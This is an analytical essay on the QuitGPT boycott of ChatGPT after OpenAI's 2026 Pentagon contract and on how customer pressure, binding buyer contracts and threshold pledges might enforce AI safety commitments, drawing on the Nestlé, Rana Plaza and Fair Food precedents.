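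The app-analytics firm Sensor Tower provides a more independent measure. Lee (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 per cent from the previous day on Saturday 28 February. The organisers claim a rise of almost 600 per cent. From 28 February to 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged three times the level of the previous 30 days. Mint's *AI app market shift?* (2026) cites later Sensor Tower data showing uninstalls at about three times their baseline in the second week of March, so the reaction lasted beyond the first weekend.

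News of the Pentagon deal seems to have mattered more than QuitGPT's earlier campaigning. ChatGPT's American downloads were still rising, on average, in the 30 days before the deal, which included almost all of the campaign's first month. But the campaign publicised the deal, gave angry users something to join, and held a protest outside OpenAI's headquarters on 3 March.

Deleting the app does not cancel a subscription, and most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so uninstalls don't show how many subscriptions were cancelled. Lee also gives percentage changes, not the number of people who left. The table compares the two chatbots using Sensor Tower's estimates. The May figures come from *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家's summary of Sensor Tower's June report.

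| Measure | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| American downloads on 28 February, compared with the day before | Down 13% | Up 51% |
| American daily users on 28 February, compared with the day before | Down 13% | Up 5% |
| Worldwide daily users on 2 March, compared with the day before | Up 3% | Up 10% |
| Share of the AI assistant market at the end of May | 46.4% | 10.3% |
| Monthly users in the June report | More than 1.1 billion | 245 million |

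The one-day fall of 13 per cent overstates ChatGPT's losses, because people who use it for work or school may not open it on a Saturday. According to Lee, daily users in America were only 2 per cent below the previous week's level. Website visits fell by 17 per cent, but Lee appears to have compared a Sunday with a Monday.

Claude could grow very fast without taking a large share of ChatGPT's users. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, so if Claude had doubled its audience entirely with people who left ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost less than 2 per cent of its mobile audience.

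ChatGPT also kept growing. OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users at the height of the boycott, and its phone apps first passed 1 billion monthly users in May. We can't calculate a growth rate from these figures, because one is for weekly users and the other is for monthly users of the phone apps, but they rule out a collapse. ChatGPT might still have grown faster without the boycott.

ChatGPT's market share was falling long before QuitGPT. It was 81 per cent in March 2024, according to Mint, and just under 50 per cent in March 2026, an average loss of about 1.3 percentage points a month. The fall to 46.4 per cent at the end of May was not clearly faster.

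### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI revised the Pentagon contract within three days. The original text, which the company published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), allowed the military to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes" but barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. As Axios' *Scoop* (2026) explains, this did not cover information that the government could buy from data brokers, such as people's locations, web browsing and finances.

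On 2 March OpenAI published additional wording barring the military from intentionally using its system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with commercially bought personal information. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a further agreement. Axios reported that the two sides had not yet signed the new wording.

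The amendment was a narrow improvement. It bans only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, which leaves room to argue over whether the ban covers information about Americans that the military collects while pursuing something else. It also keeps the permission for all lawful purposes.

OpenAI did not change the clause on weapons either. Under it, the military may not use the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This is weaker than a flat ban because it depends on what those rules require. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so later changes to them could not loosen it. OpenAI also says it supplies its models only through the cloud, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need to run one on board.

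In a July statement of national security principles, OpenAI repeated its limits on surveillance, weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But OpenAI has not published the full contract, so outsiders can't check whether it matches the company's description.

This became a problem in September, when *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported on documents obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. One described models with "minimal refusal rates" for military work. OpenAI said the document was an early draft and that it had rejected the phrase. According to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*, a Pentagon lawyer first confirmed the document, then withdrew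 the confirmation. OpenAI may well be right about the draft, but only the signed contract could settle the matter.

### Customers, employees or officials?

Customers, employees and outside critics put pressure on OpenAI during the same three days, so the content of the amendment is a better guide than the timing to which group mattered most. Its main addition covered surveillance that might be legal but that AI would make much easier, such as analysing purchased data. Noam Brown, a prominent OpenAI researcher, said that the original wording had left "legitimate questions unanswered" on this point (TechRadar). QuitGPT had made only a general demand about mass surveillance, and the amendment reads more like a reply to people who had studied the contract closely.

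Altman also wrote his explanation for employees before sharing it publicly. He told them that OpenAI should not have rushed the announcement and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Almost 500 OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter during the dispute, according to the conservative news site Townhall. A lab can replace 200,000 subscribers more easily than a few dozen of its best researchers, who could move to a competitor.

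Customers probably added to the pressure. The Decoder mentions the cancellations and Claude's rise to the top of Apple's App Store alongside the criticism from staff, but gives the leaks about Altman's negotiations as the most likely reason for the rapid retreat. One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose by 775 per cent on 28 February, which embarrassed the company even if the reviewers had never paid it. This fits King's finding that media attention predicts a concession better than most other factors.

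There is less evidence that officials forced the change. Axios reports that Altman approached Michael about reworking the contract, and a Pentagon official said the new wording proved that the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The Pentagon had reason to agree quickly because it had just lost Anthropic and did not want to lose OpenAI too.

So employees and expert critics were more likely than customers to have caused the amendment, though customers made the criticism harder to ignore. Customers had less success with the demand that was most clearly theirs, about executives' political donations. Neither the amendment nor the July principles, as Broadband Breakfast describes them, addressed it.

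### A reward for refusing

Some of Claude's new users wanted to reward Anthropic more than to punish OpenAI. On Friday 27 February, before most people could have heard of OpenAI's deal, Claude's American downloads rose by 37 per cent and its in-app subscription revenue by 28 per cent. ChatGPT's downloads rose that day too, by 14 per cent. Claude's share of the AI app market then rose from 5.1 per cent in February to 10 per cent in April.

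The dispute does not explain all of this growth. Claude ranked 124th in the American App Store in late January and had climbed roughly 100 places by 22 February, before the talks with the Pentagon broke down. Anthropic had also recently made it easier for people to move their chatbot's memory to Claude, so switching took less effort.

A buycott like this gives a lab a reason to refuse a contract, but the government can punish the refusal. On 3 March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to bar military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. In August a California judge found that the designation under one of those laws was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

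In September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court required only a reasonable concern about the supplier's reliability. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's objection that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought that the law required malicious intent. Anthropic has challenged the decision, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors that rely on Claude face legal risk and disruption while the designation stands.

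The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it campaigned for AI safety (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026)). If that reasoning stands, any lab that insists on similar limits risks losing both its Pentagon contract and its sales to Pentagon contractors, and other customers would have to make up for those losses.

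Anthropic could afford the loss. It reported about $17 billion in revenue for the third quarter, so even the full $200 million contract was worth little more than 1 per cent of that. The same refusal might ruin a smaller lab. Most of Anthropic's growth probably came from businesses, which it relies on far more than consumers, so it can't be credited to the people who left ChatGPT in March.

### Is Claude a cleaner choice?

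Anthropic also works for the military, and critics of the switch see this as a reason not to reward it. Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole un modello più permissivo da OpenAI* reports that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI signed agreements with the Pentagon in 2025, covering logistics, intelligence and combat. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) also found that all four companies work closely with the military. Anthropic wanted to continue this work within limits, and Amodei said he objected only to "a narrow set of cases".

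The objection is decisive for someone who opposes all military use of AI, but much weaker for someone who shares QuitGPT's demands, which concern surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic gave up a contract to keep its written limits on those two uses, and OpenAI accepted wording on them that Anthropic had rejected.

QuitGPT's website also recommended Google's Gemini. That advice is harder to defend because Google, like OpenAI, updated its military agreement to cover classified networks. Gemini had 27.7 per cent of the market at the end of May, nearly three times Claude's share. A former ChatGPT user who chose Gemini may have left one company over its Pentagon contract and begun supporting another with a similar one. The campaign also suggested smaller services, such as Confer and Lumo, which it said offered more privacy.

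This switching did not reduce the use of AI. Sensor Tower expected people to use AI apps for about 36 billion hours in the first half of 2026, up from 17.2 billion a year earlier, and to spend $4.25 billion on them, up from $1.83 billion. Customers had some reason to move to Claude if they wanted stricter limits on surveillance, but not if they wanted to slow the AI race, because Anthropic was also taking part in it.

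In September, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called for a boycott of all generative AI in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026), because he thinks the frontier labs are knowingly doing something dangerous without public consent. His boycott would deal with the problem of switching, but it would be much harder to keep up, because people who gave up every chatbot would have no close substitute.

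### The planned share listing

OpenAI's plan to go public gives the boycott a new way to put pressure on the company. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, when investors valued it at $852 billion (CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). That month, Caswell (2026), in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, linked the planned listing to the renewed attention to QuitGPT. Brockman, whose donation started the campaign, said in November that OpenAI could go public in 2027.

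By December OpenAI was in a weaker position. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), which draws on American press reports, says that the company's revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, barely changed in two months and about 20 per cent below its internal target for the quarter. OpenAI had raised only $11 billion of the $20 billion it was seeking at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic had just completed the largest share listing in history.

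The boycott does not explain OpenAI's revenue shortfall. The Wall Street Journal attributed the slowdown largely to weak interest in OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. A $50 billion run rate that is 20 per cent below target implies a gap of about $12.5 billion, and the organisers' 200,000 cancellations would account for less than half of 1 per cent of that gap. About 2.1 million people would have to cancel $20-a-month subscriptions to reduce the run rate by even 1 per cent.

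Consumers also matter less to OpenAI than they did when QuitGPT began. Businesses now provide most of its revenue, up from about 30 per cent, as Ryan reports in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*. QuitGPT has begun to reach some larger customers through their members. At the University of Edinburgh, one supporter collected 500 signatures on a petition for the university to cancel a contract worth more than $1 million a year. Cancelling it would cost OpenAI as much revenue as losing about 4,200 people with $20-a-month subscriptions.

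Investors may still react to a boycott that barely affects revenue. Brockman told employees in December that going public would bring more scrutiny of OpenAI's business figures. If OpenAI were listed and worth $1.25 trillion, the average share-price fall that King found after boycott announcements would reduce its value by almost $6 billion, though perhaps only briefly.

The listing would also make OpenAI's finances easier to see. American rules require a company to publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. The company must include audited accounts and describe the main risks to its business, but it does not have to disclose how many people cancelled or why.

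## How can pressure from customers be turned into commitments that last?

People who cancelled ChatGPT over the Pentagon deal can't check whether OpenAI keeps to its amended contract, and most successful boycotts leave customers in a similar position. Some campaigns have dealt with this by relying on a written code or by persuading large buyers to sign enforceable contracts. A pledge that takes effect only when enough people sign helps with the earlier problem of getting customers to act together.

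### A boycott that policed a code

In the 1970s Nestlé promoted infant formula in poor countries with free samples, advertising and saleswomen dressed as nurses. Mothers who used the samples could stop producing milk and then have to buy formula, which many families over-diluted to save money or mixed with dirty water. The Infant Formula Action Coalition, an American campaign group, launched a boycott of Nestlé in Minneapolis on 4 July 1977. The boycott soon spread to Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Europe.

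In 1981 the member states of the World Health Organization adopted a code on marketing breast-milk substitutes, with the United States voting against. The code bans the promotion of formula and lets companies give health workers only scientific and factual information. It covers every manufacturer, which made it easier for Nestlé to give in to customer pressure, because a rival that kept handing out samples would be breaking the same rules. But the code has legal force only where governments write it into law.

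In 1984 Nestlé promised to follow the code fully and set up an independent commission to audit its marketing. Campaigners then suspended the boycott but kept watching the company through the International Baby Food Action Network (IBFAN), which six campaign groups had founded in 1979. In 1988 IBFAN accused formula companies of flooding hospitals with free and cheap supplies, and campaigners relaunched the boycott soon afterwards.

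This is much like the strategy that sustained restraint in the repeated game between two labs, where each lab cooperates as long as the other does. Scattered shoppers could use it because the code already defined a breach and IBFAN looked for breaches for them.

The second boycott has been less successful, and was still going in 2026 without a settlement like the one in 1984. Nestlé says it follows the code as governments have implemented it, and that many of the accusations are unfounded or rely on IBFAN's own reading of the rules. In 1999 Britain's advertising regulator ruled that the company could not support its claim to market formula "ethically and responsibly". After nineteen aid groups in Laos announced a boycott in 2011, auditors hired by Nestlé reported that the company had embedded the code well in its business, but they found promotional material that broke the code or Lao rules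 in 4 per cent of the shops they visited. A shopper in another country can hardly tell whether such material is a lapse or company policy. The threat to resume a boycott also becomes less effective once campaigners have carried it out and the company has adapted.

Legislation has been more durable. By 2020, 136 countries had some legal measures based on the code, although few had adopted all of it. The boycott wasn't responsible for all of these laws, but they don't depend on shoppers staying angry.

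### Contracts that bind the buyers

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing at least 1,138 people, many of them making clothes for foreign brands. Donaghey and Reinecke note in *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* (2017) that auditors had inspected two of the building's factories shortly before the collapse. Three weeks after it, with the disaster still in the news, clothing brands and two global union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh.

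The Accord was a legally binding five-year agreement. Independent inspectors checked the factories and published what they found. Brands had to make their suppliers carry out repairs, and had to stop buying from those that refused. If a brand didn't do its part, the unions could take it to arbitration.

Acting together made the brands' threat much stronger. Suppose that repairs would cost a factory $250,000 and that each of its five buyers brings it $60,000 a year in profit. If one buyer left, the factory would take more than four years to lose as much as the repairs cost. If all five left, it would lose $300,000 in the first year. By May 2017 the programme had inspected 1,524 factories and terminated 71, according to the Bangladesh Accord's *Accord Quarterly Aggregate Report May 2017* (2017).

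The unions began arbitration against two brands in 2016, and both cases ended in settlements. IndustriALL, one of the union federations, reports that one brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund for workers. The repair money comes to at most about $13,000 per factory, but the unions won it at least three years after the disaster, when few shoppers were still thinking about what had happened. Customers were not told which brands the unions had accused, because the tribunal kept both names confidential, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Termination Orders Following Settlement by the Parties* (2018).

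Walmart, Gap and other North American retailers set up a competing scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Its members also promised to improve factories, but *Thinking beyond Accord and Alliance*, a commentary in The Daily Star, complains that the brands kept complete control of inspections and avoided the lawsuits that third parties could bring under the Accord.

In its final report, the Alliance said that factories had corrected 93 per cent of the faults it identified, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018). The Clean Clothes Campaign, which favoured the Accord, put the Accord's figure at 89 per cent. But the Alliance, which covered only about half as many factories as the Accord, had dropped 178 factories for making too little progress, which would raise the average for those that remained. The two figures are too close, and too dependent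 on each scheme's own counting, to show that binding contracts produced more repairs.

The schemes differed more clearly in how long they lasted. The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, and its members planned to hire a local company to monitor their suppliers. A binding successor to the Accord is still running, with 248 brands and 1,766 factories in September 2026, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. This fits Donaghey and Reinecke's 2017 conclusion that a company-led scheme could solve problems effectively in the short run, but that lasting oversight needed workers' representatives to help run it.

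The successor still has plenty to do. By June 2026 inspectors had verified repairs for 81 per cent of the 156,325 problems they had found, according to the RMG Sustainability Council (2026), which runs the programme. More than a third of these problems came to light after the first inspections, so the lower percentage doesn't mean that factories have become less safe since the Clean Clothes Campaign's count. Many factories were also outside both original schemes. NYU Stern (2017) estimated that the Accord and the Alliance together covered only about 63 per cent of workers in Bangladesh's export clothing factories.

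Farmworkers in Florida used a boycott to win binding contracts. In 2001 the Coalition of Immokalee Workers, whose members are mostly immigrants, called for a boycott of Taco Bell over the low pay of the people who picked its tomatoes. Customers knew Taco Bell far better than they knew the tomato farms, and students campaigned against it on their campuses. Its parent company agreed to the coalition's demands four years later.

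The Fair Food Program, which the coalition launched in 2011, made such deals part of a permanent system. Large buyers sign legally binding agreements to pay an extra penny a pound, which goes to the workers, and to stop buying from growers who break the programme's code of conduct. A separate council monitors the farms. More than a dozen food companies take part, including Walmart, and by 2023 the programme protected workers in ten states. Supporters credit it with helping to end forced labour on participating farms. A grower who breaks the rules can still sell to companies that haven't signed, so the penalty becomes more serious as more large buyers join.

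Once Taco Bell had signed, the coalition could enforce the contract itself, so it no longer needed students to keep boycotting the chain. Customers of AI companies would need to find someone who could enforce a contract with those companies.

### Pledges that take effect together

A customer who would join a successful boycott may still refuse to be the only one who leaves. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) distinguishes this fear of acting alone from free-riding with the example of a town that needs a dike to stop a flood. A resident may stay at home because he expects too few others to turn up and his work to be wasted, or he may free-ride because he expects enough others to build the dike without him.

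An ordinary assurance contract deals with the first reason, since nobody has to start work until enough people have signed. It deals with the second only if everyone has to sign. Even then the residents may fail to agree, because someone who expects another person to refuse gains nothing by signing. With 25 residents, there are more than 33 million combinations of choices in which no resident would gain by changing only their own choice, and the town gets its dike in only one of them.

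Tabarrok therefore adds a payment to signers if the pledge misses its threshold. He calls this a dominant assurance contract because in some cases the payment makes signing the better choice whatever others do.

Suppose ten companies use the same chatbot. Each would gain $100,000 if the chatbot's maker accepted independent inspections, but would lose $60,000 by switching to a competitor. The maker will certainly accept inspections if enough of the companies switch. An organiser collects pledges to switch and promises $5,000 to each signer if too few sign. The table gives one company's gain in thousands of dollars.

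| Pledges needed | Other companies that sign | Signs an ordinary pledge | Signs a pledge with a bonus | Doesn't sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | Nine | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Ten | Eight or fewer | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Eight | Eight or nine | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Eight | Seven | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Eight | Six or fewer | 0 | 5 | 0 |

When all ten pledges are necessary, the bonus makes signing better than refusing in every case. If everyone signs, the organiser pays nothing, but if one company refuses by mistake, the organiser owes the other nine $45,000.

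If only eight of the ten companies need to sign, a company that expects eight others to do so would rather benefit from their pledges without signing. The bonus still rules out the outcome in which nobody signs, because a company that expected failure would sign to collect $5,000. In Tabarrok's model, exactly eight companies would sign, though all ten would prefer to be one of the two that don't.

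The organiser also needs to know roughly how much people care. Tabarrok's original paper on dominant assurance contracts concentrates on getting people to contribute when the organiser already has a good idea of the right project. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), he nevertheless presents the mechanism as a challenge to the economist Paul Samuelson, who thought people would understate how much they valued a public good to avoid paying for it. If people's valuations are private and spread evenly between zero and some maximum, a large contract on the terms most profitable to the organiser succeeds only about half the time, even if the good costs nothing to produce. A LessWrong post, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, argues for a similar reason that these contracts usually can't raise much money.

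Laboratory results are more encouraging. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, put people in groups of ten and gave them two minutes to fund projects that cost 300 experimental dollars. Each player had a private valuation between 20 and 100. In some campaigns, players received a bonus of 20 per cent of their pledge if the group missed its target. A bonus limited to pledges made in the first minute raised the success rate by more than half. It worked about as well as a bonus on every pledge and cost less. Players kept contributing in the second minute, when they could no longer earn a bonus, apparently because they had seen others cooperate.

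These players were pledging money that the experimenters could collect. A boycott organiser would also have to check that people had cancelled and had not signed up again under another name. The organiser could take a deposit from each signer and return it after six months without a subscription. Someone would also have to fund the bonus, although offering it might attract signers. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024), in *Signaling Quality*, find that a bonus can show investors that a project is sound, because an organiser who expects to succeed risks less by offering it.

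The bonus only encourages people to sign, so a pact between labs would still need an enforcer.

### Who could play the large buyer's part in AI?

The closest AI equivalent of the Fair Food Program would be a contract in which a large customer promised a nonprofit that it would stop buying from any lab that broke a safety pact. No public example of such a contract exists. Several kinds of organisation have shown that they can put this sort of pressure on an AI company, but they have mostly used it for other purposes.

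Fifty business customers each paying $10 million a year would account for 1 per cent of OpenAI's run rate in late 2026. The petition at the University of Edinburgh is an attempt to use this buying power, but there is no sign yet that the university has cancelled its contract. A company that gave up the best model might fall behind competitors that kept it, so business customers would face a collective action problem too. If competing companies agreed to drop a supplier, they could also face antitrust claims.

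Cloud companies could do more damage, because a lab that loses its computing power can't train its next model. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Some Microsoft employees had been protesting for months. Microsoft was enforcing its own rule against mass surveillance of civilians, and a cloud company could conceivably adopt a similar rule about safety pacts. But no cloud company has publicly cut off a frontier lab for breaking a safety promise. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have stakes in Anthropic, so each would lose money by punishing the lab it has invested in.

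Insurers have so far mostly avoided AI risk instead of demanding better conduct in return for cover. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG and two other insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. An exclusion gives a lab no reason to be careful unless careful labs can get cover that others can't. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company does tie insurance for AI agents to a safety standard, but a standard for a product doesn't limit how fast a lab develops the next one. Labs can also do without insurers much more easily than nuclear operators could. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle large claims.

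Governments buy a lot of software and can write conditions into their contracts, but their record is discouraging. Wired reported in August 2025 that the American government's purchasing agency had dropped xAI from a planned deal after its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler. The following month the agency announced a deal for Grok at 42 cents per government organisation. The Pentagon's action against Anthropic in 2026 shows that a large buyer can also punish a lab for restraint. If a lab depended on a few powerful customers, they could more easily hold it to a pact they supported or push it out of one they didn't.

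Employees can withhold labour instead of money. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Altman, and he returned within five days. They were defending their chief executive, not asking the company to slow down. In 2026, objections from OpenAI's staff probably did more to change the Pentagon contract than cancelled subscriptions did, and employees of several labs signed the July letter on pacing. But no lab's employees have publicly promised to stop work if their company breaks a pact.

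A threshold pledge might suit AI researchers well. One researcher who refuses to work on a forbidden training run can lose a job and valuable shares without stopping the run. If the pledge took effect only when 100 colleagues had signed, nobody would take that risk alone. The signers would still have to accept that their shares might fall in value, and each could hope that others would make the sacrifice instead.

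### How would customers know that a lab had broken a pact?

The pact would first need terms that an outsider could test. The Nestlé boycotters could point to a free sample of formula in a maternity ward. A promise to develop AI at a responsible pace gives customers nothing similar to look for, but a limit on the computing power used for one training run would give them something, as long as an inspector could see every run.

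Like the labs, customers could rely on an inspector's verdict without seeing the evidence. The inspector could publish the lab's name, the rule it broke, the date and whether it had fixed the problem. The Accord's successor lets anyone look up a factory's inspection report and progress on repairs, but the 2016 arbitrations kept the accused brands anonymous. Customers couldn't boycott a lab if its name were kept secret, although a buyer with a binding contract could still act if the inspector told it privately.

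False accusations are also a danger. Suppose one lab in ten breaks the pact each year, and an inspector detects 80 per cent of breaches but wrongly accuses 5 per cent of the labs that comply. In 100 annual inspections, the inspector would on average report 8 real breaches and make 4.5 false accusations, so more than a third of the accusations would be wrong. If a second inspector with the same error rates independently checked each accusation, only about 3 per cent of the confirmed ones would be false. Buyers would have good reason to wait for the second inspection, but not for the year or more that the Accord's arbitrations took, because by then a lab might have finished training its next model.

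Customers would also have to want the lab to comply. Some would prefer faster progress, like the subscribers who sued over an alleged slowdown, and they might reward a lab for breaking the pact. They could use an inspector's report to identify that lab as easily as customers who want it to comply could.
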